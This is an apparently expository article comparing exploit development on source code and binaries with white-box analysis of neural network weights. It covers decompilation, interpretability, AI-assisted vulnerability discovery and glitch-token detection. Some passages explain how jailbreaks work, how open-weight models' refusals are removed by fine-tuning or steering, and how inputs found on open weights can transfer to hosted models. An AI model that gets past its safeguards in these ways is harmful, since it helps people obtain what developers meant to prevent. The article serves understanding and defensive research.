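# Source-Code and Binary Analysis in Exploit Development Compared with White-Box Attacks on Neural Networks

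## What is being compared: source code, binaries and weights

Exploit development means turning a flaw in a computer system into a working attack. Criminals and intelligence services do it, as do testers whom software companies pay to find flaws first. Their methods depend on what they have access to. If they have a program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, they can read it. If they have only the binary, the machine-code file that a computer runs, they have to reconstruct much of the information in the source. With neither, they can only send inputs to a running copy of the program and watch what comes back.

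Neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image recognition, are made available in ways similar to software. Some developers publish a network's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the network's outputs. Researchers in both fields speak of white-box access (holding a system's internals) and black-box access (sending inputs and seeing outputs). These shared terms suggest that an attacker with a network's weights is in about the same position as an exploit developer with a program's code, but how far that is true depends on whether the code is source or binary and on which step of the work is being compared.

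*Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a long-established coordinator of reports on software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is explicit. CERT/CC counts design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes, as well as coding mistakes, so the definition also fits neural networks. If a developer trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests and a cleverly worded message gets it to comply, the chatbot has a vulnerability, even though no line of its code is wrong. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to get a chosen effect. The typical exploit for a language model is a jailbreak, an input that makes the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

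### What a compiler throws away

Programmers write in languages such as C, with named variables, declared types (whether a value is a whole number, say, or a record with several fields) and comments for their colleagues. The processor needs almost none of this information, so a compiler drops most of it when translating the source code into machine instructions. According to *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), names, comments and much of the type information are lost or survive only in part, and loops and conditions become jumps between instructions. To make programs faster, compilers also copy small functions into the places that call them, write out the repetitions of a loop one after another, and delete code that has no effect.

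After compilation, a binary can still carry a symbol table, which pairs the names of functions and global variables with their addresses, and debugging information, which links instructions to lines of source. The program runs without either. Vendors usually strip out both, which is standard practice according to *SK2Decompile* (2025); this makes the file smaller and reverse engineering much slower. An analyst of a stripped binary must even work out where one function ends and the next begins, as *Behavioral Containment* (2026) notes.

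*Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) gives a small example of what is lost between source code and binary. In the source, a function called `bmp_create` takes an image, a width and a height. It stores the dimensions in fields with those names, calculates how many bytes each row needs, and requests memory for the whole picture. In the output of a decompiler, a tool that rebuilds approximate source code from a binary, the function is called `sub_401580` and its inputs are `a1`, `a2` and `a3`. The height field appears as the number four bytes after `a1`, and a helper named `ALIGN` appears as plain multiplication and division. All the arithmetic remains, so a reader who doesn't know that the function concerns pictures can still see that it multiplies two numbers derived from its inputs and requests that much memory.

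In *SoK*, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe compilation as many-to-one. Different source programs can yield the same binary, so no analysis of the binary can determine which of them its author wrote. Decompilers are instead designed to produce readable code that behaves the same way as the binary. Analysts then combine static analysis, which means examining the program without running it, with dynamic analysis, which means examining it while it runs on chosen inputs. Both terms carry over fairly easily to neural networks, where static analysis means studying the stored weights and dynamic analysis means running the network and recording its activations, the intermediate values it computes on a given input.

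### Weights have no lost original

A network's designers write ordinary code to specify its architecture, meaning which operations the network performs and in what order. Most of these operations are multiplications of large tables of numbers. The weights start out random. A training program feeds the network examples and measures how far its output is from the desired one. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, the network does something useful with weights that no person chose.

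Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) with a video game, where a character speaks a line because somebody programmed it in. He writes that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. A reverse engineer's guess about a field in the stripped `bmp_create` is right or wrong because a programmer once named that field `height`, whereas someone who studies weights has no programmer-written original to recover.

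The training data could be considered the original. In Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, the dataset and the architecture are the source code, training is compilation, and the finished network is the binary. This analogy describes developers' work rather well, since they often repair a failing network by adding examples and training again, but it is less useful to an attacker. A careful reader can work out from source code what a program will do with a given input, but can't do the same for a language model from its training data, and there is far too much of that data to read. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) adds that training, unlike compilation, cannot be repeated exactly. With a reproducible build, anyone can recompile a program and compare the result with the published binary bit by bit, whereas a second training run on the same data with the same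 code will almost certainly produce different weights.

### Who holds what

Access to software takes roughly three forms: source code, a binary, or a remote service that accepts requests. For networks, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for outside safety evaluators. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, usually through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model. Grey-box access adds limited internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes all activations, the ability to fine-tune the model (continue training it on new data), and gradients. A gradient is the set of rates at which the network's output changes as each part of its input changes.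 Anyone with the weights can compute it, using the same calculus that training applies to the weights.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term "white-box" in two ways. It defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and classes an attacker who has the weights but not the data as gray-box. By that definition, most attacks on published models would be gray-box, because most developers who release weights do not release the training data. But when NIST discusses inputs that fool a deployed classifier, it requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters. The looser definition is more convenient for the comparison with software.

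"White-box" also has more than one meaning in software. Software testers usually mean that they have the source code. Canavese, Regano and colleagues (2020), in *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process*, use the term for an attacker who fully controls the machine running the program and may well have only the binary. Someone who has a model's weights looks much more like this attacker than like a tester with the source code.

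### Olah's table

The fullest statement of the analogy comes from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse engineer networks into parts people can understand. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares the parts of a program with the parts of a network and calls this "quite a deep analogy".

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
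|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| The compiled binary | The weights |
| The processor (or software imitating one) that runs the binary | The architecture |
| What the program holds in memory as it runs | The activations in each layer |
| A single variable, kept at some place in memory | A single neuron, or a direction in the activations that stands for a feature |

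A network's architecture corresponds to a processor because it fixes which operations are available, while the weights, like instructions, determine what those operations accomplish. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations that may combine many neurons. Olah admits that features are hard to define satisfactorily. Defining them as properties that people can name would exclude any that people do not understand.

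Olah takes the table seriously because the input space is so large. An input of only 100 bytes can take 256<sup>100</sup> values, more than 10<sup>240</sup>, and a photograph is far larger, so nobody can learn what a program does by trying every input. Programmers can understand programs because they can read the code, and the code is short. If a routine begins by rejecting any file whose first byte is not the letter P, someone who reads that one line knows what happens to 255 out of every 256 possible files. Code is in this sense a non-exponential description of the program's behavior, because it stays manageable however many inputs there are. Weights are a finite description of a network's behavior, and Olah proposes that people might learn to read them in the same way.

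Restricting the analysis to realistic inputs, an approach Olah once favored, leaves far fewer cases than considering all possible inputs, but Olah now thinks there are still too many, since an arbitrary object could enter any given photograph from any side. The largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters when Olah wrote, but compiled operating systems are also enormous, and people often make sense of them eventually. Olah concludes that interpretability should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and that nobody should expect a standard recipe.

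The argument holds only if activations can be divided into parts that people can understand separately. A statement such as `y = x + 5` means nothing until the reader knows what x and y stand for, and someone working from a binary must first find out how memory is divided into variables. Likewise, a weight only describes how one activation affects another, so its meaning depends on theirs. If the activations cannot be divided this way, the weights are a finite description that nobody can read. Many individual neurons are not understandable parts because they respond to several unrelated things, which Olah calls a really tricky problem. Olah offers the note as informal intuitions, without experimental support, and it is best read as a research program that could still fail.

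### Altering a copy and attacking a deployed system

People use the phrase "attacking an open-weight model" for two activities that software security has long distinguished. The attackers Canavese and colleagues describe own the machine that runs the program. They can pause the program, inspect its memory and rewrite it, and they do so to skip a license check, cheat in a game or extract a secret key. An intruder trying to break into someone else's network starts with much less access, perhaps only the ability to send requests to a web server like any other visitor.

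Altering one's own copy of a network resembles cracking a program. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists many ways to do it, including fine-tuning, steering (pushing the activations in a chosen direction while the model runs), pruning weights, and merging the model with others. Current safeguards typically fail against these changes. This can be dangerous because a model without its refusals may help with things its developer meant to prevent. But the changes affect only that copy, and a hosted version of the same network still refuses as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly defines jailbreaking in terms of prompts that bypass safeguards, so the term does not cover altered weights.

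Attacking a deployed model means finding an input that works on a system somebody else runs, whose weights the attacker cannot change. This is the counterpart of a remote exploit. A private copy of a model helps in preparing the attack. Exploit developers work out an attack on their own machines before they use it elsewhere, and someone with a network's weights can do the same to find an effective input, then send it to the service. The service may run the same published weights, perhaps behind extra filters, or a different model altogether. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that inputs found with one model's weights can work on others, in some cases even unrelated ones.

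One case falls between the two. An attacker can alter a model's weights and distribute them as the genuine download, so that other people run the tampered version. Like a doctored software installer, this attack depends on deceiving the person who downloads it. The distinction is otherwise fairly clear, and it affects what an experiment can show. If researchers remove a model's refusals by editing its weights, they have not shown that anyone could write a prompt with the same effect.

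### The objection from security

Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that the comparison with open-source software fails for security. They reject the inference that, because many people can inspect open-source software and catch its flaws, a language model with open weights, data and training code should also be safer and more trustworthy. They argue that poor reproducibility prevents users from checking that published weights came from the published data, that inspecting weights reveals much less than inspecting code because weights have no clear semantic link to behavior, and that developers cannot patch a model easily and reliably.

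Zingg and colleagues' last point is that the person who can install a fix is not always the one at risk. A flaw in a web server mostly endangers whoever runs the server, so they have a reason to install the fix. A jailbreak may harm someone other than the person running the model. A person who wants a model's help in building a weapon has no reason to install an update that would make it refuse, and can keep running the old weights offline indefinitely. Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently favours attackers.

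They qualify this in several places. Openness has also helped defenders, since much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of closed models came from work on open ones. The ordinary code in a training pipeline still benefits from public review. Even for software the advantage is disputed, and they cite one empirical study that found no significant difference in the number or severity of vulnerabilities between open and closed programs. Their paper reviews other people's results and takes no measurements, so they leave future research to quantify how much risk each open component adds.

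Olah disagrees with Zingg and colleagues less than it first appears, because they compare weights with different things. Olah compares them with a binary, and nobody expects strangers to catch the flaws in a program whose vendor publishes only a stripped binary. They do differ on whether people can learn to read weights as a description of behavior. Olah thought in 2022 that people might. Zingg and colleagues judge that in 2026 people mostly cannot, though they say better tools could change their assessment. Even tools that let researchers read every weight would not change all of it, because a developer still could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

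## Finding flaws by reading code, and what can be read directly from weights

Someone who has a program's source code can often find a vulnerability without running the program. Auditors begin with code that handles input an attacker can control, such as a function that unpacks network messages. They follow that input to an operation that could do damage, such as a copy into a fixed-size buffer or a database query. Then they look for the check that should come before the operation. If the check is missing or wrong, they have found a possible vulnerability.

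A search for flaws can exclude most of a large program at the start by keeping only the functions that outside input can reach. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a tool that lists every function in a project, marks the ones that accept outside input, and follows the calls from there. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, this left 390 of 15,232 functions. A language model then judged that 49 of those deserved a close look. The method depends on a complete map of which functions call which, because if the tool overlooks a call, it discards any functions reachable only through that call.

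### A length below zero

A standard textbook example shows how small the mistake can be. A program receives a message that begins with a number, `len`, which gives the length of the text that follows. The program has set aside 16 bytes for this text. Before copying it, the program checks `if (len > 16)` and rejects the message if this is true. The check looks right because it rejects a length of 17 and accepts 16, which fits exactly.

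But the programmer declared `len` as an ordinary whole number, which in C can be negative, and an attacker sends −1. Since −1 is not greater than 16, the message passes the test. The standard copying function takes its length as an unsigned number, which cannot be negative. A computer stores −1 in 32 bits as 32 ones, which equal 4,294,967,295 when read as an unsigned number. (On a 64-bit machine, the conversion gives a far larger number.) The program tries to copy that many bytes into a space for 16 and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. If the programmer had declared `len` as unsigned, the test would have compared about four billion with 16 and rejected the message.

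In the source code, an auditor can see the declaration of `len`, the declared size of the buffer, the test and the copy within a few lines. The binary has lost the name and the declaration, but the mistake is still there. On the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, a program makes such a test by comparing two numbers and then jumping to another place depending on the result, with separate jump instructions for signed and unsigned numbers. An analyst who finds a signed jump used to check a value that later serves as a copy length has found the same flaw. The size of the buffer is harder to recover, because the binary shows only how much memory the function reserves in total. Decompilers help with such reconstruction.

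### Automated static analysis

Programmers have automated this kind of reading for more than two decades. Static analysis tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep search code for patterns that often accompany vulnerabilities, including paths that carry unchecked outside data to a dangerous operation. They are fast and apply the same checks to every function, while a human reader's attention can lapse over thousands of them.

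They also raise many false alarms. In the example above, the missing check is harmless if every function that calls the copying code has already rejected negative lengths, but a tool that looks at one function at a time can't detect that. Warning about the check would then waste someone's time, but suppressing all such warnings would miss real flaws. Korda and Evron's review of earlier studies gives false-positive rates from a few percent to over 40%, depending on the tool, its settings and the code. In a survey they cite, only about 20% of developers actively used such tools. Those who use them often complain that irrelevant warnings make it easy to overlook an important one.

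The tools also find only flaws that someone has written a rule for. Many vulnerabilities involve no dangerous operation. A login function that lets in the wrong person may be sound as code, and a reader has to know what a login function is for to see the problem.

### Language models as code readers

Language models can apply that sort of knowledge to code. The security researcher Sean Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, tested one on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found a use-after-free flaw there by hand. In this kind of flaw, a program frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it, although other data may have taken its place. To spot this one, a reader has to notice that the login code frees a record of the user without always creating a new one, and that code elsewhere may still rely on the old record.

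Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines, containing the login code and the functions it calls, and told it to look for use-after-free flaws. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times and reported no flaw 66 times. Heelan also counts 28 false positives, although these figures add up to 102. When given about 12,000 lines, o3 found the flaw only once in 100 runs. But one report from this larger test described a flaw Heelan had not known about, in which one connection logs off and discards the user record while another is still using it. From that report, Heelan also realized that his proposed fix for the first flaw was insufficient. He puts the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50, so someone still had to read many bad reports to find a real flaw.

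Within a year, models had improved a great deal. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview searched open-source projects for flaws. The model first ranked each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that interprets raw data from the internet might get a 5. The researchers then assigned separate copies of the model to different files, starting with the highest-ranked, and had a final copy filter out trivial reports. Each copy read code to find suspected flaws and ran the program to test them, so the results come from both reading and experiments. For memory errors, a crash detector could confirm a finding with near certainty.

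The oldest flaw they describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It resembles the textbook example. OpenBSD kept a list of gaps in the data that another computer had acknowledged receiving. When a new acknowledgment arrived, it checked where the acknowledged range ended but not where it started. This was usually harmless on its own, but a second mistake would crash the machine if the start of the range was both before a gap and after the highest byte acknowledged so far. Those conditions seem contradictory, but OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result, which is wrong when the numbers are far enough apart. Because nothing checked the start, an attacker could choose one that passed both comparisons. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run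 that found this flaw cost less than $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

A flaw in the video software FFmpeg went unnoticed for 16 years. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and records in a table which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table can hold numbers up to 65,535, and it uses 65,535 to mean "no slice". The slice counter can go higher. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but in a frame with 65,536 of them, one slice gets the number that means "no slice", and FFmpeg writes outside its memory. Anthropic reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Much of this testing was fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures, and a generated video is very unlikely to have that many slices in one frame. Someone reading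 the code doesn't need such a video to see that the slice counter can exceed the table's limit. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes.

FreeBSD, a related operating system, had an even simpler mistake for 17 years. The code copied part of a network message into a buffer with 96 bytes left, after checking only that the length was at most 400 bytes.

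Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test of whether five other models could find the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws. When the testers supplied the whole file, none of the models identified either flaw completely in eight attempts each. When they supplied only the function containing the flaw, several models did much better. GPT-5.4 then picked out the correct OpenBSD function in all eight attempts, usually with two of the three parts of the explanation. Semgrep sells a static analysis tool and concludes that such tools should select the code for models to read. That seems plausible and agrees with Heelan's results, but eight attempts with a simple prompt are a weak comparison with a thousand runs by a model that could also test its ideas.

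### How many of the findings are real

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% of the findings they checked to be real vulnerabilities and 62.4% to be high or critical.

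The projects' maintainers have judged the findings less favorably. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through Anthropic's public ledger after nearly five months and found 202 findings marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Among the findings with ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Five Mythos reports on curl, a program for transferring data, turned out to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives. These figures don't refute Anthropic's, since about 2,100 reports were still open and the ledger covers only a tenth of all findings. Reviewers and maintainers may also be answering different questions, because a vulnerability has to break a security policy and a maintainer may say that the policy never covered the case.

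Curl's maintainers nevertheless saw bug reports improve. They had closed their bug bounty, which paid for reports, during a flood of worthless AI submissions, but *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes the situation since about March 2026 as "high quality chaos". The work has moved to checking reports and fixing bugs. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

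The models have also probably not found most of the flaws in the code. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test by the security company Echo in which three leading models read the same three projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. All three models found one of these, exactly two models found each of another 20, and only one model found each of the remaining 100. If the models' searches were roughly independent and most of the issues are real, so little overlap means that each model found only a small share of the flaws in the projects.

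### No line to point at

The same method fails almost immediately on weights. Untrusted input is easy to locate in a language model because it all enters at the same place, but knowing this doesn't rule out any large part of the network, as it ruled out most of OpenSSL. In a standard network, nearly every weight helps process every input. Some large models activate only some of their weights for each word, but they use the rest for other words.

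A neural network multiplies and adds numbers whether it is answering a question about cooking or one about explosives, so there is no dangerous operation to look for. No single comparison like `len > 16` decides whether a model refuses a request. Olah pointed out that a single weight has no meaning apart from the activations it connects.

Weights next to the input are an exception. In image-recognition networks, they multiply the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so people know what each weight applies to. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that researchers have often displayed this first layer as pictures. To interpret weights deeper in the network, Voss and colleagues first had to find out what the neurons at both ends of a connection respond to. They could then show, for example, that a neuron for cars combines windows in the upper part of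 its view with wheels in the lower part. Finding out what a neuron responds to requires running the network, so this is not purely static analysis.

Even then, the weights can be misleading. To connect neurons several layers apart, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights between them. One neuron detects boundaries between finely patterned and smooth areas, whichever side the pattern is on. Fine patterns raise its activation in some contexts and lower it in others. These effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so fine patterns appear to make no difference.

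A later paper, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), measured the problem in a language model small enough to study completely, with a single layer and 2.9 million parameters. It rewrites the model as about 331 million direct connections between units that people can mostly interpret. For the word fragment "IN", the strongest connection to a possible next fragment favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is an error, a side effect of squeezing many connections into few numbers. It rarely matters because other parts of the model outweigh it. Useful and harmful connections occur at every size, so someone who reads the largest ones first will sometimes learn something true and sometimes be misled. Removing the least effective 70% of connections hardly reduced performance, but the researchers had to run the model on about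 537 million tokens of text to identify them.

### Tokens the model never learned

Researchers can find one type of flaw in a full-sized language model largely by looking at its weights. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in its embedding table, a part of the weights with one row of numbers per token. Developers usually build the vocabulary from a different, smaller collection of text than the training data. If a string is common in the smaller collection but absent from the training data, it gets a row that the model never learns to use. The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. A model given such a token may repeat the wrong word or produce nonsense.

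Land and Bartolo (2024) showed how to recognize these rows in *Fishing for Magikarp*. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each training step. Learning counteracts this for tokens that occur in the training text, but the row of an unused token only shrinks, so its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) ends up near zero.

Some models use the same table to choose their output, and there the rule doesn't work. At every step, training makes all the wrong next tokens less likely, which pushes the rows of unused tokens in a common direction. Land and Bartolo therefore average the rows of some tokens that they know are unused, call the result *u*, and calculate for every row *e*

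1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖),

where ‖*e*‖ is the length of *e*. The value is 0 for a row that points in exactly the same direction as *u*, so low values mark the suspects.

To confirm the suspects, Land and Bartolo prompted each model to repeat the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious rows, leaving out some unsuitable for the test. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. They also ran the test on the whole vocabulary of OLMo, a model with public training data. This confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens, and 175 of those were among the 993 they had already selected from the weights.

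| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the tokens in a vocabulary were severely under-trained. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has about three times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. GPT-NeoX's developers trained its tokenizer and model on the same data, and it has very few such tokens.

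The method works because anyone can look up which string belongs to which row, as with a binary that still has its symbol table. Nobody publishes such a list for the neurons in the middle of the network. The method also detects only whether training ever reached a row. It depends on how the developers applied weight decay, and for models with a shared table, someone has to supply known unused tokens first. An under-trained token is not necessarily a vulnerability. Land and Bartolo cite evidence that such tokens could help someone get around a model's safeguards, but their own tests show only that models fail to repeat them.

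Findings from open weights can also apply to closed models. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens they had identified in open models with the same vocabulary. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* applies the same approach to gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model that shares its vocabulary with GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word. About 936 rows of the gpt-oss embedding table were very short, but they belonged to reserved tokens and stray bytes. Many of the stranger strings had unusually long rows, so a search for short rows would have missed them.

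Other detectors rely more on running the model. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that faulty tokens cluster together in the embedding table, so its detector queries the model about those clusters. It found 63.2% of the faulty tokens on average. *GlitchMiner* (2024) uses gradients to search for the tokens that make the model's predictions most uncertain.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of such tokens in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. One example is "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, which one model took for a game about building forts, although it answered correctly when the name had a space in it. The paper's own tests require a model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. Llama 3.1 8B fails at least one of these tests on 22,026 tokens, or 17% of its vocabulary, compared with the 556 tokens that Land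 and Bartolo confirmed for Llama 3 8B. Most of the difference probably comes from the stricter tests, since a model can know a word well and still miscount its letters. Checking the embedding table for short rows would not reveal that kind of failure.

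## Recovering structure from binaries and from networks

Few people can understand a large binary as shipped. Reverse engineers first run it through tools that recover some of the structure the compiler discarded, then read the output.

### From bytes to pseudocode

The work starts with disassembly, which turns bytes into instructions. The faulty check `if (len > 16)` from the textbook example might appear in a binary as the five bytes 83 F8 10 7F 05 (in hexadecimal, where 10 means 16). The first three compare a number with 16, and the last two tell the processor to jump five bytes ahead if the number was greater. The whole mistake is in the byte 7F, which makes the comparison signed. If the programmer had declared `len` as unsigned, the compiler would have written 77 instead.

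Instructions on x86 processors vary in length, and nothing marks where one ends. For example, a disassembler that starts one byte late, at the byte F8, can decode two different but valid instructions, one that clears a processor flag and one that adds to a number in memory. *VulDec* (Grasso, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature tools mostly avoid this error.

The tool then looks for the start of each function. If a call instruction contains an address, a function starts at that address. Some functions are never called this way because the program computes their addresses as it runs, so the tool has to recognize them by the instructions compilers usually put at the start of a function.

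Within each function, the decompiler divides the instructions into blocks that always run from top to bottom. It draws an arrow between two blocks wherever the program can pass from one to the other. An arrow back to an earlier block means a loop, and two arrows that split and meet again mean an `if`. If the arrows fit neither pattern, the decompiler writes a `goto`, which is a jump to another line. Mantovani, Compagna and colleagues (2022), in *The Convergence of Source Code and Binary Vulnerability Discovery*, found that Hex-Rays and Ghidra, two leading decompilers, produced one `goto` for about every 60 lines of original source, while RetDec produced one for every 11.

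A binary has storage locations but no variables. To recover variables, the decompiler follows each value from the instruction that writes it to the instructions that read it. It infers types from how values are used. A value that later serves as an address must be a pointer, and a value tested with a signed conditional jump, such as x86's JG (opcode 7F), is probably a signed number. The decompiler often cannot tell how large a buffer is.

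Finally, the decompiler prints its result as C-like pseudocode with placeholder names such as `a1`. An analyst still has to work out what the code is for.

### What experts look for

In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes how Itay Yona, an expert reverse engineer, works out what a program does. To Nanda's surprise, Yona rarely tries to decompile a whole program and considers doing so a massive waste of time. Yona runs the program on many inputs, guesses how a programmer would have written it, and checks the code for the few facts that would confirm or refute the guess. Beginners tend to trace every variable, while experts look closely only once they know which part matters. In that part, they may need to know exactly how many bits a function reads, since such details often cause vulnerabilities.

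Yona looks for the relevant code by its telltale patterns. Code that decompresses images constantly multiplies fractional numbers, which most code rarely does. If the part of a program that receives images calls a block full of such multiplications, that block very likely decompresses the images. The call alone would be weak evidence.

Analysts also start from the points where a program interacts with the outside world. Suppose a program displays a warning when someone types a wrong serial number. An analyst can set a debugger to pause the program whenever it opens a window, then enter a wrong number. The list of unfinished function calls shows how the program reached the warning, so the analyst doesn't have to read the code for other windows.

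People can skip so much because of decades of work on tools. IDA, Ghidra or Binary Ninja automatically disassembles a binary and produces pseudocode before an analyst sees anything, which can take hours if the binary is large. Further analysis can replace familiar structures with names, so the analyst may read one word instead of a long, heavily optimized version of the standard routine for copying a string. Interpretability has no comparable library of known parts. Nanda suggests building one by training toy networks on a single behavior, working out how they produce it, and scanning real networks for the same pattern. A match would be a clue that still needed testing.

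### How much of the source comes back

Mantovani and colleagues tested whether decompiled code is good enough for the static analysis tools that programmers use on source code. They ran eight tools on the source code of nine programs containing ten known vulnerabilities, then compiled the programs, decompiled them with three decompilers and ran the tools again. They chose only vulnerabilities that at least two tools could find in the source, so the results measure how much decompilation impairs detection and are weak evidence of how well the tools work in general.

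None of the decompilers produced valid C. Five of the tools need code that compiles, so the researchers repaired the output by hand, which took from 90 minutes to 8 hours per program. They gave up on the two largest programs, Wireshark and OpenCV, after 24 hours each. For those two, they repaired only the vulnerable functions and the functions these call, and put them back into the original source.

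The tools made 42 correct detections in the source and 30 in the decompiled code, which Mantovani and colleagues report as 71%. Their breakdown by tool shows that 2 of the 30 had been missed in the source, so the tools still found 28 of the original 42, or 67%. In 12 of the 30 cases, the tool also raised so many false alarms that the detection may be partly luck. False alarms rose by 232% on average, but the change varied widely between tools. On Wireshark, the total for the free tool Cppcheck rose from 3,113 to 20,548, while the total for one commercial tool fell slightly.

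Many of the new false alarms come from lost buffer sizes. Where the source declares an array of a stated length, the pseudocode has only a pointer, so most of the tools warn that any write to it might overflow.

The reasons for missed vulnerabilities are less obvious. In `file`, a utility that identifies file types, a programmer wanted to accept lengths from 4 to 20 but wrote "at least 4 *or* at most 20", which is true of every number. Some tools find this flaw in the source because they flag tests that always succeed. But the compiler removes such tests, so the pseudocode copies the data with no test for the tools to flag. When the researchers compiled `file` with the strongest optimization, the number of tools that found the flaw dropped from four to zero.

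Compilation occasionally makes a flaw easier to find. Wireshark had a double free spread across three functions. The compiler merged them into one function, and two tools that had missed the flaw in the source code detected it in the decompiled pseudocode.

Nguyen (2025) ran seven tools in a re-test on the same ten vulnerabilities and found larger losses. The study, a Munich bachelor's thesis titled *Comparing SAST-Tools and Code Property Graphs and their Application to Vulnerability Analysis*, measured the tools' recall (the share of the vulnerabilities they found) and precision (the share of their warnings that were correct).

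| Input to the tools | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | 57% | 19% |
| Ghidra's output | 31% | 12% |
| RetDec's output | 14% | 4% |

By this measure, about 55% of what the tools detect in source code remains detectable after decompilation with Ghidra, which suggests that 71% was near the favorable end. The lower figure doesn't mean decompilers have got worse since 2022, because many of the search rules from the first study fail or behave differently in newer versions of the tools, and 43% of the code that Mantovani and colleagues had repaired no longer compiles.

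Language models can now do some of the decompiling. Grasso and colleagues trained models on matched pairs of machine code and C functions, and the output was about 56% similar to the original source, measured by how many edits would turn one text into the other. This measure compares only the text, so a reconstruction can score high and still have `>` where the programmer wrote `>=`.

The French research institute EURECOM and two universities tested whether AI helps people reverse engineer programs. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each solved one challenge with an AI assistant in their decompiler and one without. Novices understood the programs about 98% faster with the assistant. Experts showed no statistically significant improvement overall, although they handled well-known algorithms two to three times faster. In about a fifth of the sessions, participants pursued a false suggestion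 from the assistant, such as a nonexistent buffer overflow, which could double the time they spent.

With AI, participants also produced about 66% more names, comments and types. Names participants wrote themselves were associated with better understanding, but names the AI wrote were not. Working out what to call a function may help people understand it, or they may only be able to name what they already understand. The assistant supported models such as GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current ones. Carlini and colleagues have since used Mythos Preview to rebuild source code from stripped binaries.

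### Features in place of variables

For a neural network, the early stages of this work take almost no effort. The architecture is already known, so there is nothing to disassemble and no function boundaries to find, and a standard network has hardly any control flow. The difficulty begins where a decompiler would recover variables. Nanda's notes call this a big disanalogy because software stores images and text in standard ways that an analyst already knows, while finding out how a network represents anything is hard.

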